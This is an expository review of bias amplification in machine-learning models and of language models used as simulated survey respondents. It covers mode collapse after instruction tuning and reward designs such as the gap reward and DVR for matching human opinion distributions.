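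The remaining error of 0.074 comes from the probabilities themselves, which no choice of labels can correct without outside information. Matching only the statewide totals can also further exaggerate the differences between counties, because the extra non-white labels go mostly to counties where those groups already live. The method in the last row of the table avoids this by matching the totals in each county.

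The output settings of image generators have an effect similar to that of a classifier's threshold. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) varied the settings of diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. One setting, the guidance scale, controls how strongly the image follows the requested category. With the trained model fixed, low values made the link between category and attribute weaker than in the training data, and high values made it stronger. In Stable Diffusion's portraits of lawyers, changing only the number of steps moved the share showing the stereotypical gender between 94.9% and 98.7%.

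### Too few examples

The probabilities themselves can be wrong for a group that is rare in the training data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *BRIDGE the Gap*, which looks at automated scoring of a California science test for eighth graders. Human raters give each short written answer 0, 1 or 2 points. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers, and their top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of all answers.

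Training minimizes the average error over all answers, so each group affects the model in proportion to its size. Wang and colleagues expect such a model to associate fluent writers' phrasing with good answers. It would then give some fluent writers undeserved top scores and miss good answers by English learners, widening the score gap between the groups.

To test this, they took five questions with about 200,000 answers each and trained on only 1% of the training portion. This left roughly 5 to 26 top-scoring answers by English learners per question to train on, while the test sets stayed large. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, ten times per question. The gap in the share of top scores was 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points wider in the predictions than in the human scores. This increase was small, 3% to 9% of the existing gap, but statistically significant on all five questions.

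Their remedy, BRIDGE, generates the missing examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrites a fluent writer's top-scoring answer in the style of an English learner, keeping the scientific content. A second model discards rewrites that do not resemble real student writing. The researchers added 20 such answers per question and compared the result with adding 20 more real answers, 20 duplicates or 20 paraphrases of existing answers.

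| Amplification, in points | No additions | Real answers | Duplicates | Paraphrases | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Question 2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Question 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Question 4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Question 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

BRIDGE roughly halved the average without noticeably changing accuracy, which stayed between about 89% and 94%. Its apparent lead over real answers is uncertain because results varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.3 points. No method, including using real answers, helped on question 4.

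Adding 20 top-scoring answers also raises the share of high scores among English learners in the training data, which could lead the model to score the whole group higher without getting better at recognizing good answers. The duplicates raise that share in the same way but left the average unchanged, so the new content probably matters. However, a lower net figure can come from fewer missed good answers or from more undeserved top scores, and only the first helps the students who were marked down.

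An earlier study by an overlapping team is more reassuring. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared average scores on 21 questions from the same test. With about 1,000 or 30,000 answers by English learners, the gap in the model's scores did not differ significantly from the gap in the human scores. With about 200, the gaps still did not differ significantly when the model was trained on a natural mix of students, but training on equal numbers from both groups shrank the median gap from 0.49 to 0.37 points, which shows that rebalancing can overcorrect. The two studies are compatible, since differences as small as those in the BRIDGE experiment would be hard to detect with so few questions.

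Both studies treat human scores as the truth, so neither would detect raters who undervalue English learners' answers. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) suggests that such errors matter more than how much data a group has. In its experiments, underrepresentation alone had no clear effect on fairness, but adding more data from a disadvantaged group could do harm when that group's labels were systematically biased. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) shows that amplification can occur in a simplified regression model even when two groups are the same size, though it studies gaps in prediction error rather than in predicted shares.

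### Stopping too early

Even when the data contain enough information about a minority, a model may learn it late. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) analyzes gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The paper splits the total error L into a majority part L₁ and a much smaller minority part L₀. A "stereotypical" model is one that training on L₁ alone would converge to, and a "representative" model is one that training on the full L would converge to.

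They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the two kinds of model come in close pairs when L₀ is small enough. Almost everywhere else, a step that reduces L also reduces L₁, so training mostly fits the majority. If training gets near a stereotypical model, the slope is tiny and progress is slow. Reducing the remaining distance to a fraction ε takes at least (1/Λ) × ln(1/ε) units of training time, where Λ bounds how sharply the error surface curves.

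In their one-parameter example, the majority's error is L₁ = x²/2 and the minority's is L₀ = δ(x − c)²/2. The majority's error is lowest at x = 0, the minority's at x = c, and the total at x = δc/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.01, a model that has reached x = 0 needs about 227 more steps to cover 90% of the distance to the point where the total is lowest. Even then it is almost as far from c as before, because a single parameter can't fit both groups. Longer training helps the minority much more when the model is large enough to fit both.

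The experiments show the same pattern. Bachoc and colleagues removed 99% of one class from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, leaving 50 pictures of it among about 45,000. They compared how many passes through the data each model needed to reach 90% accuracy overall and 90% on the rare class. The smallest network, with 543,000 parameters, needed 5.5 times as many passes for the rare class, and the largest, with 42 million, needed about 2.5 times as many. In census data where high-income women were 3% of the training set, the factor was about 5.

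Getting all 50 rare pictures wrong would lower overall accuracy by only 0.11 points, so overall accuracy barely shows the problem. The counts of passes use accuracy on the training pictures, however, and a network can memorize 50 pictures without learning to recognize new ones. But in a test with satellite images, accuracy on new images from the minority also improved late.

In practice, the effects of scarcity and early stopping are hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues stopped training once accuracy on a validation set had not improved for three passes, so some of the amplification they measured may come from stopping too soon.

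### What a constraint on shares can repair

A constraint on output shares can undo the distortion from the decision rule if the probabilities are sound and the target shares are right for each group. It can't make up for what a model failed to learn from too little data or training.

Suppose human raters gave 80 of 1,000 English learners the top score. A model gives it to 60 of them, 50 correctly, and misses 30 students who earned it. A constraint that raises the total to 80 adds 20 top scores. If the model ranks the remaining 940 answers well, most of these go to students who earned them. If it can't tell good answers by English learners from weak ones, on average fewer than one of the 20 goes to a student who earned it (20 × 30/940). The group's share is then right and the measured amplification from this group is zero, but about 29 of the 30 students still don't get the score they earned.

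## Survey respondents simulated by language models

In a simulated survey, a language model reads a description of a person and answers questions as that person. Researchers use these "silicon samples" to test questionnaires and policies cheaply, and sometimes to replace human respondents. Although they usually want to know how opinion is divided, much of this work trains and grades models on whether each simulated person gives the same answer as the real person.

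### From a profile to an answer

Ziaei turned data on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, into profiles of about 60 words each. One profile describes a 68-year-old Roman Catholic man from Australia who is strongly traditional, generally trusts others and is moderately active in his community. Ziaei prompted the model to answer a question exactly as the person described would, with a single number from the response scale.

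The 10,000 test cases cover six questions in twelve countries. The questions ask how important family is, whether men make better political leaders, how much confidence people have in religious institutions and in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are ever justifiable.

Eleven models answered without any training on the survey. Ziaei also fine-tuned two of them (continued their training) on up to 100,000 real answers to fifteen other questions. *Supervised fine-tuning* raises the probability of the answer that each respondent gave. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) raises the probability of the respondent's answer relative to a different answer that someone else gave to the same question. Both methods treat the recorded answer as the correct one.

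Ziaei computed the dispersion ratio for each question in each country and averaged the results. A third measure, the *Wasserstein distance*, is the average number of steps the simulated answers would have to move along the response scale to match the real distribution. The main results use *greedy decoding*, which always takes the model's most probable answer.

### More accuracy, less spread

| Model | Accuracy | Dispersion ratio | Wasserstein distance |
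|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, before instruction tuning | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Tulu 3, after supervised instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Tulu 3, after DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Tulu 3 (DPO), fine-tuned on the survey with DPO | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, supervised fine-tuning on the survey | 52.9% | 0.68 | 0.89 |
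| Qwen 3.5 9B, fine-tuned on the survey with DPO | 53.0% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Most common answer for each country and question | 63.2% | 0 | not reported |

The first four rows show Tulu 3 through *post-training*, the stages that turn a model trained to continue text into an assistant. Tulu 3 is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that the research institute AI2 post-trained and released stage by stage. The first stage, *instruction tuning* on example requests and responses, halved the spread and raised accuracy by less than one point. The later stages restored almost none of the lost spread.

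Some of that drop in variation was a correction, since the original model's answers varied more than real ones. But the Wasserstein distance to the real answers rose from 0.52 to 0.71, so the narrower answers were a worse match overall. The comparison is imperfect because the original model can't follow a chat prompt, so it received the same content as a text to complete.

Fine-tuning on the survey raised accuracy by 8 points for Tulu 3 and more than 14 for Qwen, but it also shrank the spread further in both models. Both moved toward always giving a country's most common answer, the strategy in the last row.

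The Wasserstein distance improved, however, with Tulu 3's falling from 0.69 to 0.55, the lowest of any post-trained model in the study. The distance can improve even when the spread of answers narrows, because it also depends on where the answers lie. Suppose half of a country's respondents answer 2 on a ten-point scale and half answer 4. A model that answers 4 half the time and 6 the other half has the right spread but a distance of 2. A model that always answers 3 has no spread but a distance of only 1. Fine-tuning made Tulu 3's answers less spread out but moved them closer to where the respondents' answers lie.

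### Who loses the most

Countries differed widely around the average of 0.50. In Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, the fine-tuned Tulu 3 kept 70% to 87% of the human spread. It kept 28% in Indonesia, 25% in Kenya, 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria.

Accuracy scores don't reveal this loss of spread. The model was most accurate for Indonesia, Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Nigeria, at 61% to 68%, but it kept no more than a third of the spread in any of them. Accuracy is naturally higher where one answer dominates, and giving that answer to everyone also removes the spread.

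The original Llama model showed no such gap between the five Western countries and the other seven. The gap appeared after instruction tuning, when the ratios were 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others. Survey fine-tuning widened it, with ratios of 0.76 and 0.33. Ziaei suspects that the other countries are less well represented in the training text, but did not measure this. The Qwen models had almost no gap at any stage, so post-training doesn't always produce one.

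The most extreme case is the question on whether wife-beating is justifiable. The fine-tuned Tulu 3 answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, which was correct 79% of the time. GPT-4o also gave this answer for everyone. But actual respondents in Kenya averaged 3.44 on the ten-point scale, where 1 means never. Someone using either model to find where attitudes to domestic violence need to change would see no problem anywhere. The fine-tuned model also lost most of the spread in answers on the importance of family, but this matters little because nearly everyone gives the same answer.

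Simulated Americans show similar distortions. The Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. A companion report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In Huang and Lee's study of vaccine attitudes, 26% of real respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe, but the three models gave that answer for 0%, 1% and 5% of simulated respondents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated 34% as disagreeing, compared with 4% of real respondents, and its errors were 2.7 times as large for Republicans as for Democrats.

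### Narrow answers and narrow probabilities

Greedy decoding could produce much of this loss by itself. Like a threshold, it erases minority answers even when the model's probabilities are right.

To estimate how much variation in answers the profiles can account for, Ziaei grouped real respondents with nearly identical profiles. Ziaei calculated that a system answering with each group's average would have a dispersion ratio of only 0.31. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that conventional statistical models trained on survey data also lose variance, and that language models were less accurate but kept more realistic diversity.

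In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, the fine-tuned model's ratio was even lower than the ratio for group averages. Ziaei concludes that the model discards variation the profiles support. Its answers do lose that variation, but the model may still have learned it, because taking the most probable answer can hide real differences between groups.

To separate the two explanations, Ziaei reran both DPO models at higher *temperatures*. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks among its options. At a temperature of 1.0, where a model draws answers in proportion to its own probabilities, only 3.7% of Tulu 3's answers changed, and its dispersion ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. Qwen's rose from 0.62 to 0.65.

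This is strong evidence that the probabilities of these two models are themselves too narrow. If drawing at random changes fewer than 4% of the answers, the model must give its top answer an average probability of about 96%, yet that answer is right only 58% of the time. Ziaei didn't repeat the test on the models with supervised survey training or on the earlier Tulu 3 stages, so greedy decoding may account for more of the loss in those models.

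In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 combinations of profile and question, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1.0. For 57 combinations, all 50 answers were identical. This is an example of *mode collapse*, in which a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few options when the target distribution has many.

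Raising the temperature further is not a practical remedy. The temperature divides the difference between two options' log-probabilities, and a 70/30 split needs a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. On some tasks that asked for a random choice in stated proportions, the difference was more than 14, so restoring a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

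Jang and colleagues measured the problem at each stage of post-training in OLMo-2, another openly released model. Their metric was the *total variation distance*, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. On a set of random-choice tasks, the distance was 0.24 for the original model, 0.32 after supervised instruction tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further training by itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because a version of Qwen2.5 with much additional training on code did slightly better than the original (0.17 against 0.20), while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.54.

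### Getting the spread back

Further training on real answers can help. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) applied supervised fine-tuning to four small instruction-tuned models, using three large surveys, including the World Values Survey. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question agree. If people split 70/30 on a yes/no question, two of their answers agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The answers of a model that always says yes agree 100% of the time, which is 1.72 times the human rate.

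Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 is correct. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four had ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. Fine-tuning on small amounts of data could make the ratio worse. For the model that started closest to 1, it rose to 2.22 on one survey before recovering.

This result fits the theory of proper scoring rules, since supervised fine-tuning minimizes the log score. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the model's rate of agreement can't differ from the population's by more than the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the gap between the model's expected log score and the best possible one. A model with a nearly optimal score must therefore have nearly the same diversity as the population.

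The study measures a model's probabilities rather than its most probable answers, so it does not contradict Ziaei's results. A fine-tuned model could pass this test and still lose the spread of answers under greedy decoding. The rate of agreement is also the same for a 70/30 split as for a 30/70 one, so a model could match the diversity of human answers without matching the opinions themselves.

Ziaei tried an easier fix for the fine-tuned Tulu 3: sending a random 5% of the questions to the small Qwen model, which had no survey training. On held-out cases, the dispersion ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62, the Wasserstein distance fell slightly from 0.54 to 0.51, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Nigeria's dispersion ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36. In a smaller development sample, sending 40% of the questions to Qwen brought the ratio to 0.97, which is about the right spread, but much of that spread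 came from the weaker model's mistakes, and the Wasserstein distance was worse than with no mixing.

Researchers can also ask the model for the whole distribution of answers. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o what percentage of Americans would choose each answer to 100 survey questions. Its estimates had a total variation distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers of 100 simulated people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found that stated distributions came much closer to the human ones than single answers did.

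Ziaei had GPT-4o give a distribution of answers for each profile and then drew one answer from it. The Wasserstein distance fell from 0.63 to 0.57, and answers to the wife-beating question varied again. But the overall dispersion ratio overshot 1, rising from 0.61 to 1.34, and answers on the importance of family varied twice as much as the real ones. Accuracy dropped by 12 points, partly because drawing answers at random usually lowers it.

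Separate percentages for each question also don't show how people's answers to different questions are related. For studies that need individual simulated people, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the wording and the order of the options from one person to the next. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36, and the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans followed the real ones more closely.

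### Consensus and disagreement

Instruction tuning does not make every simulation worse. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and economic choices, and tested how well 45 models predict the distribution of answers in a group. Their score is essentially

100 × (1 − model's distance from the human answers / distance of a uniform guess),

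with total variation as the distance. A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every option the same probability scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0.

Hu and colleagues then compared 13 original models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagree. They measured disagreement by *normalized entropy*, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally common. On questions with near-consensus, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and above an entropy of about 0.8, tuning made the predictions worse. For a yes/no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, so even a 70/30 question is above that threshold.

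The relationship is almost linear, with a correlation of −0.94, but this describes averages over groups of questions, and single questions will vary more. Hu and colleagues also used the method that works best for each kind of model, reading the original models' probabilities directly and asking the tuned models to state percentages. The harm on divided questions therefore remains even when a tuned model doesn't have to commit to one answer.

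A further analysis separates two effects of tuning. Better instruction following added 6.5 points on average, while narrower distributions took away 1.7. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, keeps the original model's strength on questions that divide respondents, but it scores only 8.5 overall, against 16.6 for the instruction-tuned Llama.

Hu and colleagues attribute the narrowing to reinforcement learning, which pushes a model toward a single high-reward answer. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the responses of both Tulu 3 and OLMo-2 had already narrowed during supervised instruction tuning, which uses the same kind of loss function as the original training. The tuning examples may be part of the reason, since they typically pair a request with one good response, and a narrow distribution fits such data well.

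### One answer is one draw

Survey data also have one recorded answer for each person and question. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* that treating this answer as the correct label is a mistake. People often answer differently when asked the same question twice, so the recorded answer is one draw from a distribution of answers the person might have given. A faithful simulation should reproduce that distribution.

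Accuracy then fails as a measure of quality. A model with the right probabilities gets the same score as one that is certain of the most likely answer, and a single draw can rank a worse model first. If someone who would say yes 70% of the time happens to say no on the day of the survey, a model that is certain of no scores higher than the perfect one. These reversals average out over many cases because the most likely answer comes up most often, but the perfect model and the overconfident one remain tied.

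The size of the problem depends on how varied a person's answers are. If p₁ to p_K are the probabilities of the K possible answers, the *subjectivity coefficient*, in its normalized form, is

s = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K) / ln K.

This is the same formula as SimBench's measure of disagreement, but applied to one person's possible answers instead of a population's. It is near 0 for a mathematics problem and 1 when every answer is equally likely. For three or more options, a model that puts all its probability on one answer has a total variation distance from the truth of at least

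(s ln K − ln 2) / ln(K − 1).

With five options and s = 0.9, the distance is at least 0.54, whichever answer the model picks.

Training on single answers can push a model toward this kind of certainty. If the model is flexible enough to treat every profile as unique, it gets the best log score on the training data by giving each recorded answer a probability of 1. A model that generalizes across similar people has to fit the mix of their answers, so it avoids this. Skobelev and colleagues' fine-tuning worked under conditions that favor such generalization, with many respondents per group and training stopped early.

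Wang and colleagues' method, SALT, finds people with similar profiles who answered the same question and trains the model to match the shares of their answers. It pools their answers more widely where the model's predictions are more varied, and hardly at all where one answer is nearly certain.

In a test of SALT, 193 people answered 100 survey questions by distributing a set of balls across the options to show how likely they were to choose each one. Training used only one answer per person and question. The models' probabilities were then compared with the full ball distributions of people left out of training. The total variation distance between the two was 0.57 for the untrained Qwen3-8B, 0.40 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.27 with SALT. DPO reached only 0.55, probably because it treats every option a person didn't pick as wrong, including ones they might well have chosen. SALT helped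 most on the most subjective questions. On the least subjective third, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning on two of four measures.

However, the experiment doesn't quite match the argument, because each person's single training answer was the option on which they had placed the most balls, rather than a random draw. If ten similar people each put 70% of their balls on yes, all ten training answers are yes, and pooling them gives 100% instead of 70%. SALT's advantage in this test must therefore come from differences between similar people, and the test doesn't show how well SALT recovers the variation within one person.

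## Rewards based on a group's answers

SALT uses supervised fine-tuning to fit a model to the pooled answers of similar people. Pooled answers can also guide reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for each one. The studies below mostly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt, compares each answer's reward with the average reward, and makes above-average answers more likely.

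Training a model to reproduce a split of opinion is difficult because each reward is based on a single answer, and the split only appears across many answers. Some rewards can still reproduce it, but only if they depend on how often the model already gives each answer.

### Three rewards for a 70/30 group

Take again the group in which 70% say yes and 30% say no, and let q be the probability that the model says yes.

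The *exact-match reward* is 1 if the model's answer equals the respondent's recorded answer and 0 otherwise. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) uses it to train models on individual survey answers. In a group where 70% answered yes, the average reward is 0.7 for a yes and 0.3 for a no. If the model answers yes with probability q, its expected reward equals its expected accuracy, 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when the model always answers yes (q = 1).

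The *frequency reward* gives each answer its share among the human respondents, so a yes always earns 0.7 and a no always earns 0.3. Although it uses the whole group's answers, its expected value is also 0.3 + 0.4q, because it is the exact-match reward averaged over the group in advance. The averaging removes the randomness of which respondent is drawn, but always saying yes is still the best strategy.

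The same holds for any number of options. If option k earns a fixed reward r_k and the model gives it with probability q_k, the expected reward is the sum of q_k × r_k over all options. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so it is always optimal to put all the probability on the option with the highest reward. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves this for a single choice, and *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that ordinary policy-gradient training always has an optimum without any randomness. Most training also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, which weakens the shift toward the highest-reward option but doesn't reverse it.

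The *gap reward* for an answer is the share of people who give it minus the model's current probability of giving it. If 70% of people answer yes and the model answers yes with probability q, the reward is 0.7 − q for yes and 0.3 − (1 − q), or q − 0.7, for no. When q is 0.9, the reward is −0.2 for yes and 0.2 for no, so training makes "no" more common.

What matters for training is how much more a yes earns than a no:

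| Model's share of yes | Exact match | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

For the gap reward, this difference is 2(0.7 − q). The squared gap between the two distributions, with the customary factor of one half, is

½[(q − 0.7)² + ((1 − q) − 0.3)²] = (q − 0.7)²,

and its slope is −2(0.7 − q). The reward therefore pushes q in the direction that shrinks the squared gap fastest, and the push disappears when the model's share reaches 70%. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, prove the same identity for any number of categories.

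The identity holds only if the training step treats the model's current share, q, as a fixed number. A method that directly maximized the average gap reward, (0.7 − q)(2q − 1), would instead settle at q = 0.6.

Another weakness of the gap reward is that it can correct only answers the model still gives. If "no" has dropped to 1% of answers, all eight answers to a prompt will usually be "yes". They then earn the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. When a "no" appears, its reward is only 0.29. Kulkarni and colleagues also test a version that divides the human share by the model's share and subtracts 1, which would give that "no" a reward of 29. In an experiment where a model had to spread its choices over five options, such as the five oceans, the squared-gap version fitted worst in 14 of 16 comparisons.

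### The frequency reward in practice

Ziaei tried the exact-match and frequency rewards on Qwen 3.5 9B, using 50,000 answers from the World Values Survey and eight sampled answers per prompt. The exact-match reward also included a small penalty for wrong answers that grew with their distance from the recorded answer. This reward barely changed accuracy, which went from 38.4% to 38.6%, or the dispersion ratio, which went from 0.73 to 0.70.

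Ziaei argues that the reward gives training no stable direction because people with the same profile often answer differently. But the algebra above shows that, on average, an exact-match reward pushes training in the same direction as the frequency reward. Noise probably slowed the training. The frequency run also used batches eight times as large, which would have reduced the noise further, so the two runs don't isolate the effect of the reward.

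Ziaei's frequency reward was an answer's share among people in the same country, divided by the share of the most common answer. In the 70/30 group, a yes would earn 1 and a no 0.43. This reward raised accuracy to 47.5% and reduced the Wasserstein distance from 1.01 to 0.84. But the dispersion ratio fell to 0.21, the lowest of any model in the study, and was 0 on the question about the importance of family.

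The test questions did not appear in training, so the model can't have memorized each country's most common answer to them. It had learned to give typical answers even to new questions. The ratio of 0.21 was measured with greedy decoding, so it does not show how much variety remained in the model's probabilities, but the untrained model's much higher ratio was measured the same way.

### Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards

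In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) add the gap reward to exact match. They train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 169,125 answers to 174 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans.

Their method, DVR, works as follows:

1. For every question, the researchers calculate how each demographic group answered. A group shares a single attribute, such as being Republican or being 65 or older. There are twelve attributes, plus a group for all respondents together. Combinations of attributes would leave too few people per group.
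2. The model receives one respondent's full profile and a question, and it generates eight answers, each with some reasoning first.
3. Each answer counts toward the model's running frequencies for all of that respondent's groups. The new running frequency is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times the frequency in the current batch.
4. The program picks one of the respondent's groups at random. Each of the eight answers earns the human share of that answer in the group minus the model's running share.
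5. An answer earns another 1 point if it matches the respondent's recorded answer, and 0.1 for following the required format.
6. GRPO centers and rescales the eight totals and updates the model.

For answers on an ordered scale, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", step 4 uses cumulative shares. If the model's answers lie too far toward one end, answers nearer the other end get a higher reward.

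The running frequencies are necessary because a batch holds only 16 prompts, so it rarely includes two respondents with the same question. They are noisy, however, because each new batch gets a weight of 0.2, which makes a running frequency about as reliable as an average over nine respondents.

The combined reward pushes the model past the human split, toward the most common answer. In the 70/30 group, exact match favors yes by 0.4 no matter how often the model says yes, and the gap reward cancels this only when the model says yes 90% of the time. The weights therefore set a compromise between always giving the most common answer and matching the group's split.

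The rescaling in step 6 further weakens the gap reward on questions with two options. Each readable answer earns one of two totals, and after rescaling, only their order matters. Unless the model's running share is off by more than 50 points, the recorded answer keeps the higher total and the update is the same as with exact match alone. Most of DVR's benefit must therefore come from questions with three or more options, where the gap reward can also rank the wrong answers against each other.

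### What each method gets right

Ma and colleagues used three measures to test the models on new respondents answering the same 174 questions and on 65 new questions from another survey in the same panel.

Accuracy is the share of sampled answers that match the respondent's own. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares the model's distribution f with the human distribution p through their average m:

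½ KL(f ‖ m) + ½ KL(p ‖ m),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no answers in common. Ma and colleagues average it over all pairs of question and group.

The demographic correlation, which the researchers call the "distinctive profile correlation", measures whether the model's groups differ from the overall population in the right directions. For every answer option, the researchers subtract the overall share from the group's share, once for the model and once for the humans, and correlate the two sets of differences. A value of 1 means the model's differences are proportional to the real ones, though they could all be too large or too small.

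| Method | Accuracy, same questions | Divergence | Demographic correlation | Accuracy, new questions | Divergence | Demographic correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline | 46.4% | 0.007 | −0.001 | 51.3% | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Untrained model | 39.9% | 0.169 | 0.218 | 51.5% | 0.120 | 0.231 |
| Direct distribution fitting | 47.2% | 0.008 | 0.077 | 45.9% | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| Exact-match reward | 51.6% | 0.104 | 0.301 | 53.5% | 0.103 | 0.310 |
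| DVR | 52.4% | 0.068 | 0.329 | 53.1% | 0.088 | 0.328 |

The blind baseline ignores demographics and draws every respondent's answer from the overall distribution for the question. For the new questions, it uses the real survey results, which no model had, so its scores there are only a point of reference.

The best-controlled comparison is between DVR and the exact-match reward, because they share a starting model, prompt and training method. Adding the gap reward lowered the divergence by 34.5% on the familiar questions and 14.6% on the new ones. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the demographic correlation rose slightly in all three pairs of training runs. Divergence fell in every demographic group tested, while the correlation rose in about two thirds of the groups but fell in every age group on the new questions.

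One question asked how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. Among real respondents, 52% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans chose "a great deal". The model trained on exact match reversed the difference, with 46% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans choosing that answer. DVR gave 51% and 25%, which is the right direction but only two thirds of the real gap. Ma and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, and the improvement on it was much larger than average.

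### Low divergence without group differences

Direct distribution fitting has a far lower divergence than DVR, at 0.008 against 0.068 on the familiar questions. But its demographic correlation is 0.077, lower than before any training. The blind baseline, which has no demographic information, has an even lower divergence.

This is possible because most groups answer most questions in similar ways. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which uses the same survey data, points out that Democrats and Republicans often have similar distributions even when their most common answers differ. Missing a group difference therefore adds little to a model's divergence. If 80% of one group and 60% of another say yes, a model that predicts 70% for both has an average divergence of about 0.006. A model that predicts 95% and 75% gets the 20-point gap right but has a divergence of about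 0.020, because both shares are 15 points too high.

The training targets probably also weakened the group differences. In the original method, from *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), each prompt describes one group and the target is that group's distribution of answers. Ma and colleagues instead give the model a full profile, pick one group from the profile at random, and use that group's distribution as the target. For an older Republican woman from the South, the target might be the answers of Republicans, women or Southerners.

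The best prediction under this training is the average of all these targets. Suppose 80% of Democrats, 60% of Republicans and 70% of every other group say yes. With 13 groups per person, the averages are 70.8% for a Democrat and 69.2% for a Republican, so the 20-point gap shrinks to 1.5 points, which sampling noise can easily hide. DVR also picks a group at random, but it compares the share of humans in that group who say yes with the model's share for the same group. If the model says yes for 70% of Republicans, the reward pushes this number down whenever "Republican" is picked, until it matches the human share of 60%.

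Other differences may contribute, since direct fitting also used a different prompt, no written reasoning and a different starting model. Much of DVR's demographic correlation was also there before the gap reward. The untrained model had a correlation of 0.218 on the familiar questions, and exact match alone raised this to 0.301.

A blind baseline is hard to beat on other data too. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) divided respondents to the World Values Survey into more than 600 cells by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They compared models' answers with the real ones on four questions. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the real one in each cell, averaged over cells. A baseline that gave every cell the same average distribution matched or beat the models in 157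 of 164 tests.

The median accuracy in these tests was 0.83. Da Silva and colleagues also checked whether the cells that answer alike in the survey answer alike in the simulation, and there the median correlation was 0.06. In nine of the 52 tests on models without survey fine-tuning, the model exaggerated the differences between cells, and only one of those nine tests had a correlation above 0.1. Models can therefore vary their answers by demographic group as much as people do, or more, but show the differences between the wrong groups.

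The evidence for DVR comes from one dataset and one model with four billion parameters, and Ma and colleagues did not vary the reward weights. The new questions come from the same panel, so they don't test whether the method works for another population. Matching single attributes also doesn't ensure that a model matches combinations of them. It could match Republicans and people under 30 but be wrong about young Republicans.

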